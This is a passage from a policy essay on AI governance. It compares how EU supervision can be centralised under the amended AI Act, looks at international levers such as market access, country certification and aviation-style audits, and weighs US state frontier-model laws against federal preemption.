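The European Central Bank (ECB) has the clearest takeover power. It directly supervises more than 100 of the largest banks in the EU's banking union, while national authorities supervise roughly 2,000 smaller ones. Under Article 6(5)(b) of Regulation (EU) No 1024/2013, the ECB can take over supervision of a smaller bank when this is necessary to apply high supervisory standards consistently. It can do so on its own initiative after consulting the national authority, or at that authority's request. It considers, among other factors, whether the authority has ignored its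 instructions.

The ECB has hardly ever used its power to take over the supervision of a bank from a national regulator. In the best-known case, it took over supervision of PNB Banka, a mid-sized bank, in the spring of 2019 at the request of Latvia's regulator. That August it declared the bank failing or likely to fail. The General Court upheld the takeover in December 2022.

Such rare use has two plausible explanations. National authorities may follow the ECB's guidance because they know it could take a bank away from them. Or the ECB may avoid takeovers because they are expensive and would embarrass a colleague who sits on its supervisory board. The low number of takeovers fits both explanations. PNB Banka does little to show which is right, because the Latvian authority wanted to give up the case. It shows that a takeover can help when an authority can't handle a case, but not what would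 happen if an authority refused to cooperate.

The ECB and the AI Office also start from different legal positions. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that bank supervision is an exclusive task of the ECB, and that national authorities carry out part of it under the ECB's control. Under the AI Act, national authorities supervise products like the sorter, and the AI Office has no power to take over their cases. Giving it that power would require a new law.

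EU competition law may be a better model for single cases. When the Commission opens its own proceedings, national competition authorities lose the power to deal with that case but keep their other cases. A similar AI rule could apply if an authority has not worked on a serious case for six months, has declined an offer of experts, and people in other countries are being harmed. The authority should also have to lend staff to the investigation. Otherwise the rule would encourage neglect, because an authority could save money by leaving its most expensive cases to the AI Office.

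### The permanent transfer of 2026

The July 2026 amendment went further than a takeover by permanently moving a class of products to the AI Office. The original Act already let the AI Office supervise a system if the same company had built the underlying model. The amendment made this power exclusive and extended it to corporate groups and very large platforms.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU justify the change in recitals 31 and 32 by citing the reach of these products and the need for coherent supervision. The Commission already supervises the models and the platforms, so a national authority examining a chatbot would often have had to ask it for information about the model. For AI in a large platform, officials are to start with the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires, which should avoid some duplicate work.

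One of the exceptions that leave sensitive systems with national authorities is badly worded. It covers systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)". That article covers only financial services, so the condition makes no sense for the police. Legislators presumably meant that condition to apply only to financial institutions, but a company selling to the police might contest that reading.

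National authorities must assist the AI Office, but they can refuse to lend it experts because Article 75a(7) requires their agreement. The AI Office must notify a national authority before it bans or restricts a system in that country's market, but the authority has no right to block the decision. Its government could still ask the Court of Justice to annul the decision.

### Four months for an answer

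An authority that suspects a breach by a company the AI Office now supervises can send the Office a reasoned request through the country's single point of contact. The request must name the company, describe the facts and identify the provisions at issue. The AI Office must reply within four months, either confirming that it will use its powers or explaining why it will not. If it acts, it must keep the contact point informed of major steps and the outcome.

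The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will investigate, and the Act sets no deadline for finishing the case. Suppose the Finnish authority learns on 1 March 2027 that a model developer's own image generator is producing non-consensual intimate images, which the Act has banned since December 2026. It has to send the file to the AI Office and may wait until 1 July to learn whether there will be an investigation. If a different company had built the generator on the same model, the Finnish authority could have ordered a correction within 15 working days and then imposed a provisional ban. The AI Office is now the only authority that can take these steps for the transferred systems, much as the DPC is for many data-protection cases.

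The AI Office can fix much of this without new legislation by promising to answer requests about prohibited practices within, say, ten working days. It should also clarify the overlap with Article 75a(2), which separately lets an authority ask the AI Office to assess a suspected breach. That provision sets a lower standard of proof and mentions neither the contact point nor a deadline. A cautious authority will use the contact-point route and cite both provisions, but a country that has not named a contact point can't use that route.

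### What governments objected to

The transfer was contentious throughout the negotiations. In February 2026 governments submitted 226 pages of comments and amendments on the wider bill. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* interpreted these as a sign that governments increasingly wanted to regain control over the bill's most sensitive parts. According to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act*, a second draft then defined the AI Office's powers more narrowly, for example by allowing companies to ignore a simple request for information.

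Governments' objections to the transfer varied widely in their replies to that draft, collected in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). Italy said it understood the rationale and mainly wanted a clear definition of "undertaking", the word that decides which companies count as one group. Spain did not object to the basic transfer. Germany supported central supervision of large platforms and of systems from developers of systemic-risk models, but opposed going much further. It argued that the transfer would make responsibility depend on who built the model instead of how risky the product was.

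| Government | Request or concern | What the final law does |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Leave financial supervision with the existing authorities | Exempts certain systems that financial institutions provide |
| Italy, Czechia | Define "undertaking" | Keeps the word, without a definition in Article 75 |
| Netherlands | Exclude deployers, or at least policing, migration, justice and public benefits | Excludes deployers outside the provider's group, the authorities' own police and border systems, and the administration of justice, but not public benefits |
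| Estonia | Limit the AI Office to cross-border cases | Has no such limit |
| Ireland | For large platforms, let the AI Office act only if the home authority has not | Gives the AI Office exclusive competence |
| Poland | Stop companies from avoiding supervision by splitting into separate legal entities; involve national authorities when public data is at stake | Covers companies in the same group and requires the national authority's help |
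| Sweden | Let authorities refuse requests for help that would seriously disrupt their own work | Gives no express right to refuse |
| Slovakia | Let authorities raise concerns on their own initiative | Lets them send requests, with a reply due within four months |
| Austria | Apply the same independence rules to the AI Office as to national authorities | Does not do so in the articles on the AI Office's powers |

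The Netherlands also warned that if the AI Office declined a case, national authorities could not step in even if they suspected a breach. The final law requires the AI Office to explain its refusal, but the national authority still can't act. This seems to me the strongest objection to the transfer. A refusal may be reasonable for an office with few staff and a large backlog, but it leaves the people affected with no other supervisor. Legislators could fix this by returning a case to the national authority whenever the AI Office declines it or misses the deadline.

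Portugal asked how the AI Office would coordinate with the country where a serious incident occurred. The AI Office only has to inform the authority where the provider or its representative is based, so the Portuguese authority may not hear about an incident in Portugal. Sending the same message to the authority in the country of the incident would take almost no work.

In April the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations* (2026) still listed the division of powers among the issues in its talks with Parliament. A European source quoted in Agence Europe's *European Commission confident of agreement between EU Council and European Parliament* thought the two sides were not far apart on the AI Office's powers. The Council's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) includes statements by Belgium and the Commission for the June adoption, neither of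 which mentions the transfer. The exceptions had probably satisfied some critics, though others may have cared more about postponing the high-risk duties in the same law.

### The Commission's case for centralisation

The Commission's main practical argument was that one team could do the work with fewer people. It needed 53 extra posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff, according to the Council of the EU. In December 2025 it estimated that leaving the task with member states would take 117 posts, or about four per country.

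A saving of 64 posts is plausible, because 27 teams would otherwise have to learn how the same few companies' products work. But both figures are the Commission's estimates for its original proposal, before legislators added several of the exceptions. The saving also depends on the Commission filling its posts, since hiring 20 people instead of 53 would reduce spending further only by reducing supervision.

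The Commission replied that the independence requirements for market surveillance authorities don't apply to the AI Office, which has the powers of such an authority but isn't one. It pointed out that it already enforces competition law and the EU's other digital laws in this way. This answers the legal question better than it answers Austria's concern about supervision by a body with political functions, since the Commission also negotiates trade with the home country of most frontier developers. But a national authority is hardly more independent if its minister wants to attract those companies. Publishing each refusal to investigate, with the reasons, would reassure national authorities more than debating the AI Office's legal status.

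### Choosing between the three methods

The choice depends mainly on how many companies there are, how much local knowledge the cases require, how quickly harm spreads and how much work the central regulator can handle.

| | Dispute settlement | Takeover of a case | Permanent transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | Many | Many, with a few neglected cases | Few |
| Local knowledge | Important | Needed, but national staff can supply it | Of little importance |
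| Speed | A provisional ban limits the harm during the dispute | The national authority's delay is causing harm | Harm reaches many countries before they can coordinate |
| Work for the centre | Little per case | Heavy, but occasional | Constant |

The staff needed for permanent supervision grows with the number of companies, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the AI Office needs 6 person-weeks to settle a dispute, 60 to take over a case and 40 a year to supervise one company permanently. Supervising 15 model developers would take 600 person-weeks a year, or about 14 people working 44 weeks each. Supervising 1,000 makers of hiring tools would take more than 900 people. If the AI Office left those makers to national authorities and each year settled ten disputes and took over five neglected cases, it would need about eight people.

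By this test, the 2026 transfer makes sense for a model developer's own chatbot. There are few such developers, changes to their products take effect in every country at once, and the AI Office already has to understand the model. National authorities should keep supervising the application sorter, because there are many similar tools and inspectors may need to know local employment law and talk to recruiters in their own language. The AI Office should settle disputes about it, but would need the power to take over a case only if a national authority had plainly abandoned it.

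It is harder to decide who should supervise a system that a model developer sells to welfare offices for assessing benefit claims. The number of developers is a reason to choose Brussels, but every country has its own benefit rules, and an official who doesn't know them may not notice that the system is rejecting people who qualify. Under the amended Act, the AI Office supervises the developer while national authorities supervise the welfare offices. A joint team would probably work best, with the AI Office testing the model and national officials checking a sample of rejected claims.

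## Securing compliance in jurisdictions the regulator cannot command

The Court of Justice can eventually fine an EU government that ignores the AI Act, but it has no power over the governments of the United States, South Korea or Kenya. Most frontier developers are based outside the EU, and a model that one country supervises badly can harm people in many others. To influence a foreign government, a regulator has to offer something that government wants or withhold something it needs.

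| Method | Effect on the other jurisdiction | Who controls it | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | Its companies must meet the rules to sell abroad | The AI Office, for models sold in the EU | Companies make a separate version or stay away |
| Recognition of equivalent rules | Its companies avoid a second round of checks | The Commission and EU legislators | The rules drift apart, or a court cancels the arrangement |
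| Certification of whole jurisdictions | All its AI companies gain or lose access together | A new international body | A large country refuses to take part |
| Conditions on funds or chips | It loses money or equipment | Governments that have either to give | It finds another supplier |
| Agreements with companies | Its government need not do anything | Any regulator the companies will talk to | Companies drop promises that become expensive |

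Agreements with companies are the quickest method because they bypass governments. Several American developers, for example, signed the EU's code of practice. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, leading AI companies promised to withhold models whose risks were unacceptable. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, Anthropic acted consistently with that promise in April 2026 when it gave only selected organisations access to its Mythos model. But no authority could have compelled it to do so, and another company might have decided differently.

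### What the EU's market can export

The AI Act applies to every developer that sells a model in the EU, so the AI Office can set conditions for companies whose governments it cannot influence. A company may then follow the same rules everywhere, because one product is cheaper to maintain than two. The law professor Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect".

Researchers disagree about whether EU rules lead AI developers to comply worldwide. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) set out both sides in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. One argument is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere but give the full documentation only to Europeans, which costs little once the model is built. Iradukunda argued in 2025 that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, so adapting the model for each market would cost more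 than following the code worldwide.

Each argument may hold for different duties. Suppose a developer makes a profit of €500 million a year in the EU. Testing whether its model can help someone make biological weapons costs €10 million, and it sells the same model in Brazil. But a rule that makes the model refuse some profitable requests might cost the developer €600 million a year if it applied the rule worldwide, and €60 million if it did so only in Europe. If a separate European version costs €20 million a year to maintain, the developer will make one. The EU can therefore export testing rules more easily than restrictions on what models do.

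A developer can also keep a product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because it considered the regulatory environment unpredictable.

Some governments rely on the effects of EU rules outside the EU. Schwab and colleagues found only one relevant instrument in Switzerland, and their expert reviewers attributed this to reliance on the AI Act. The Swiss benefit when a developer makes its model safer for the EU and sells them the same model. But they aren't protected by duties that a developer can limit to EU customers, such as giving documentation to companies that build on its model.

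### Recognition and chips

Recognizing a country's rules as equivalent rewards it for having good ones. The EU does this for personal data. Once the Commission finds that a country protects personal data adequately, companies can send data there without extra safeguards. But these findings can be struck down in court, as the Court of Justice did with those for the United States in 2015 and 2020.

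Under Article 39 of the AI Act, certifiers based in a country that has an agreement with the EU may check high-risk systems for the European market. For frontier models, the AI Office could start by accepting test results from the UK's AI Security Institute instead of repeating the tests. Schwab and colleagues note that the institute tests whatever models companies choose to submit. The AI Office would therefore first have to confirm that Europeans are getting the version the institute tested.

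Chips give a government more leverage because few companies can make the most advanced ones. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three groups for access to AI chips. Ten EU members would have had nearly free access while the other 17 faced caps, so a foreign government could have split the EU's single market in two. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The EU has its own source of leverage in ASML, the Dutch company whose machines are essential for making advanced chips. But the AI Office has no say over ASML's export licences, which the Dutch government decides.

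### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) combines several of these methods. It proposes that governments create an International AI Organization to certify countries rather than individual companies or models. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips and other inputs. The system would exclude military and intelligence uses.

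National regulators would still do most of the inspecting:

| Inspector | Whom it inspects | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National regulator | Developers and data centres in its country | To enforce the common standards |
| International organisation | National laws and regulators | To decide whether the country deserves a certificate |
| International organisation, if a government asks | Developers in that country | To do technical work the country cannot afford, while its government imposes any penalties |
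| Another government, as an option | Foreign regulators or developers | To check standards whose technical basis it will not share |

This division protects trade secrets, because international inspectors who examined the leading laboratories could learn how to build their models and pass the knowledge on. If American officials inspect American laboratories, the organisation mainly needs to know whether those officials do their job. It would judge each country by its results as well as its laws, as the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering.

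Trager and colleagues sketch a version in which each country would license frontier models trained with more than a set amount of computation, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Their example of a 10²⁴-operation threshold for models is a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers, so a developer could avoid getting a licence only by finding an operator willing to risk its own.

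A country would have to stay fully compliant to keep its certificate. It could presumably lose the certificate by repealing the required laws or failing to enforce them, or by trading freely with uncertified countries if the organisation makes the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A fair procedure would first give the country time to fix its faults, as the Financial Action Task Force does. But the organisation would need a faster procedure for emergencies, because a developer whose national regulator has stopped working could release a dangerous model before a one-year deadline expires.

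The trade condition is the cleverest part of the proposal because it deals with two kinds of free-riding. A country that attracted developers with lenient rules would lose its certificate, and developers there would lose their customers in member countries, so they would have little reason to move. Each member would also rather keep trading with the offender and leave punishment to others, but doing so would put its own certificate at risk. The restrictions would apply automatically, so governments would not have to organise enforcement and could avoid it only by agreeing to change the rules.

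The certificate covers everyone in a country, which is unfair to a careful developer whose government is careless. But that developer would have a strong reason to lobby for a better regulator.

### Audits and downgrades in aviation

Aviation agencies have inspected governments in both ways for decades. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, began mandatory safety audits of its member states in 1999. Its auditors examine a government's aviation laws, the number and training of its inspectors, and how it licenses airlines and deals with faults. If they find that a government allows operations that pose an immediate safety risk, ICAO can declare and publish a "significant safety concern". ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, so other governments decide how to respond to the warning.

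The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also done its own checks since 1992 on whether foreign aviation authorities meet ICAO's standards. It gives those that fail a Category 2 rating. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer inspection, but cannot add new ones. American airlines also have to stop putting their own flight numbers on those airlines' flights.

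| Country | FAA downgraded it | FAA restored it | Time in Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | December 2008 | November 2012 | 3 years 11 months |
| Mexico | July 2010 | December 2010 | 4 months |
| India | January 2014 | April 2015 | 14 months |
| Thailand | December 2015 | April 2025 | 9 years 4 months |
| Mexico again | May 2021 | September 2023 | 28 months |

The list includes close American allies and important trading partners, so the FAA does not reserve downgrades for weak or hostile countries. Each of these governments eventually recovered its rating. India's cabinet approved 75 more full-time inspectors eleven days before the FAA announced its decision. That was too late to prevent the downgrade, but it suggests that the threat alone can lead a government to hire more staff, which a central AI regulator would also want.

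The effects are uneven, however. Mexico regained its rating in four months but lost it again a little over ten years later, so a quick repair may not last. Thailand took more than nine years to regain its rating, even though Japan and South Korea had also blocked new flights by Thai airlines after an ICAO audit in 2015. Inspectors can also reach different conclusions under the same standards. ICAO withdrew its own warning about Thailand in 2017, long before the FAA was satisfied.

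ICAO's average score for how well governments carry out its safety requirements rose from roughly 60% in the early 2010s to nearly 70% a decade later. The audits probably helped, but aid, new technology and airlines' own interest in safety could also explain some of the rise. Showing that downgrades prevent crashes is even harder, because most countries have too few crashes for a meaningful before-and-after comparison.

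Helping jurisdictions comply also matters. Trager and colleagues describe how ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, identified a fault and then organised the effort to fix it. Experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and France, the UK and Singapore donated courses.

Foreign airlines are easier to regulate than foreign AI models for two reasons. An aircraft has to land, so the FAA can identify its airline and keep the aircraft out, whereas a company can use a foreign model over the internet, or run a copy, without customs officers seeing anything. Passengers can also choose other airlines when the FAA stops one from expanding, but a country that bans the best AI model may have no equal substitute.

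### Why the most powerful states can refuse

A small country that sells most of its AI products abroad would need a certificate, but a country with a large home market could lose its foreign customers and still have a profitable industry. If members also depend on that country's chips and models, cutting off trade would hurt them too, and the country could threaten to cut them off first.

A European regulator that threatens to ban American models has to consider that the US government can also withhold them. According to CSIS, the US government issued an export-control directive on 12 June 2026 that blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The block did not cover every later model, since the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing newer Anthropic models by September.

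According to Schwab and colleagues, Anton Leicht argues that international instruments cannot bind an American government that considers control over domestic AI development strategically necessary. He advises countries without frontier developers to focus on how people use models within their borders.

Trager and colleagues write that powerful states share an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but that their interests in AI regulation diverge more. Some might use inspections to learn about a rival's laboratories. If a key state left, the stronger version of the agreement could lose its compulsory trade restrictions or collapse. They suggest starting with a small group and reserving seats on the governing board for countries with the most advanced AI industries. This might persuade a hesitant government to join, but it would not compel one that had decided to stay out.

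An international body that cannot compel compliance can still make refusal more expensive. If the EU, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil all required the same tests, an American developer would risk more revenue by refusing than if only the EU did. It would also be harder to punish the members one at a time.

Aviation regulators outside the United States could also refuse a single aircraft model without ending air travel to the country. They normally relied on the FAA's approvals, but after a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the model on 11 March and the EU's safety agency did so on 12 March. The FAA, which had approved the design, followed on 13 March. The EU agency then did its own review and let the aircraft return about two months after the FAA had.

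The trade restrictions would also be difficult to apply. A manufacturer may have used an uncertified model to design a washing machine, and nothing in the finished machine would show it. Import rules would be easier to enforce for AI services and models, because the seller can at least name the model.

Even perfect import rules would not control what a government does with a model it already has. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models after training, and found none adequate against a technically capable state running the model itself. This limits every method in this section, and the limit is serious if the most dangerous user is a government.

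### How far rules align in twenty jurisdictions

Countries can recognise or certify each other's rules only if they have rules to compare. Schwab and colleagues examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, a criterion that excluded the United States and China. They searched laws, guidance, strategies and bills published up to 30 July 2026 for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents.

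Sixteen of the twenty address at least three of these areas, so governments broadly agree on what to regulate. They differ much more in whether they make it compulsory. Of 382 provisions, only 85 are binding and in force:

| Jurisdiction | Binding provisions |
|---|---|
| European Union | 26 |
| Brazil | 18 |
| United Kingdom | 12 |
| South Korea | 8 |
| Taiwan, Australia, Singapore, Peru, Canada, India and Dubai's financial free zone, together | 21 |

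The EU and Brazil have 44 of the 85 binding provisions (52%). According to the study, ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none, but two of these, France and Germany, have to follow the EU's, so only eight have no binding rules. The study's lists identify nine of the ten. The tenth is presumably the United Arab Emirates, whose only binding provisions apply inside the Dubai free zone.

These numbers measure how much text a jurisdiction has written, which may be a poor guide to how strict it is. The researchers normally created one record for each section of a law or document, so a legislature that divides the same duty into three sections gets a higher count. They left out defence and general AI laws that do not address risks specific to general-purpose models. They built their categories partly from the AI Act, so the EU was likely to score well.

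The content of the provisions matters more than their number. Brazil's 18 provisions come from three instruments on crime, the courts and elections. The UK's 12 come from two laws, one on online safety and one on crime and policing. None of the 12 binds the developer of a general-purpose model, so a developer could comply with them all without testing its model.

Counting only binding law can also understate the pressure on companies. Japan has no binding provisions, but an expert told the researchers that recipients of ministry guidance understand it to mean "obey". Japanese procurement guidelines also require suppliers to test AI products before the government buys them. In the Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance risks losing its licence.

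Schwab and colleagues found almost no binding duties on the companies that build models. Only six of 136 provisions on evaluation are binding. They contradict themselves about South Korea. In the abstract, they write that no jurisdiction outside the EU requires developers to evaluate their models, but they later write that Article 30 of South Korea's AI law does. Their finding on serious incidents is clearer. None of the jurisdictions they studied outside the EU has a binding duty in force for providers of AI models or systems to report such incidents.

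A certifying body that required both compulsory evaluation and compulsory incident reports could therefore certify only the EU and its members among the twenty. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would add duties for developers, but none had passed by July 2026, and two Chilean experts expected their country's bill to go no further in its current form.

Governments would also have to agree on which models to cover. South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶ operations of training computation, ten times the EU's. The model must also be state of the art and meet a test of how severe its effects could be. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be in the EU's strictest class but below South Korea's threshold. If the two recognised each other's rules without settling this difference, a Korean company could sell that model in Europe without the EU's checks.

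### State laws in the United States

Most of the leading developers are in the United States, but no federal statute gives one body power over them. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own frontier-model laws instead (S.B. 53, the RAISE Act and S.B. 315, respectively). California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

All three make developers publish a safety framework and assess and reduce the risk of catastrophic harm, which they define by thresholds of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. California and New York cover only models above 10²⁶ operations whose developers have annual revenue of at least $500 million. They therefore apply to fewer companies than the AI Act and to a narrower set of harms. CSIS's comparison shows how the states differ on three duties:

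| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | The same | Compulsory |
| Reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergency | The same as California |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Yes | Removed before the governor signed the Act | Yes |

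Suppose a developer learns on 1 March 2027 of an incident that all three laws cover, with nobody in immediate danger. New York requires a report by 4 March, while the other two states allow until 16 March. The developer will probably write one report and send it to all three states by 4 March. For duties like this, the strictest large state can set the national standard without any power over the others, much as the EU hopes to do abroad.

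Illinois may have the same effect with evaluations. A developer sells the same model across the country, so an outside evaluator hired to satisfy the Illinois law will test the model that Californians use. But the report goes only to those entitled to it under that law, so California's officials would have to ask for a copy.

### Federal attempts to displace state laws

The Trump administration regards state AI laws as a burden on the industry. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI legislation but dropped it. That July the administration's AI Action Plan told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding. In December an executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined further limits on funding. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal law that would displace state laws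 on AI development for three years.

Congress can override a state law, and a court can strike it down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, but an executive order cannot repeal it. Threatening to withhold money can be very effective. In 1984 Congress threatened to withhold some highway funds from states that did not set a minimum drinking age of 21, and every state had complied by 1988. The Supreme Court upheld that condition, but Congress had written it into a statute and only a small share of the money was at risk. A federal agency that added an AI condition to a funding programme without clear authority from Congress would be in a weaker legal position.

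The federal government has relied on voluntary agreements with developers. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation can test models before release under agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to CSIS. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Meta and xAI, signed a White House accord. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company.

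The accord is national in scope, and it includes Meta, which refused to sign the EU's code. But nobody can enforce it in court, and auditors whom the companies choose and pay may be reluctant to report serious faults. The accord could still be useful if the companies published the auditors' terms and main findings, because outsiders could then see which promises each company had kept. Without publication, it gives states little reason to repeal laws that officials can enforce.

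### State experiments or one federal rule

States can try approaches that Congress would not pass. California's legislature first approved S.B. 1047, a much stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and the state adopted the lighter S.B. 53 a year later. New York then moved its bill closer to California's. The federal draft of June 2026 uses many of the same elements and adds a system of independent verifiers that Virginia and Connecticut had recently enacted. CSIS concludes that Congress should build on this work instead of treating it as an obstacle.

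States are limited as "laboratories" for AI rules because a rule in one state can change the model used in others. If a compulsory evaluation in Illinois makes a model safer, Californians get the safer model too, so comparing accidents in the two states would show no difference even if the evaluation had worked very well. Researchers would do better to count the faults that evaluators found and how many of them the developer already knew about, and to record what each evaluation cost.

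Under a single federal rule, one agency could hire the specialists that 50 states would otherwise compete for, and it could use classified information about threats. Developers would have one definition of an incident and one office to report to. Foreign regulators would also benefit, since the AI Office could negotiate recognition with one American authority instead of several. The case for a federal rule is strongest where state duties conflict, for example if one state required a developer to publish information that another required it to keep secret. It is much weaker where a developer can satisfy every state by meeting the earliest deadline.

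Congress could displace the state laws without replacing them with equally strong duties. A three-year ban on state rules would also stop Illinois from finding out what compulsory evaluations achieve. Congress could avoid both problems by displacing a state duty only where a federal one replaces it. It could set a single deadline and form for incident reports now, and let states require outside evaluations until there are enough results to decide whether to require them nationally.
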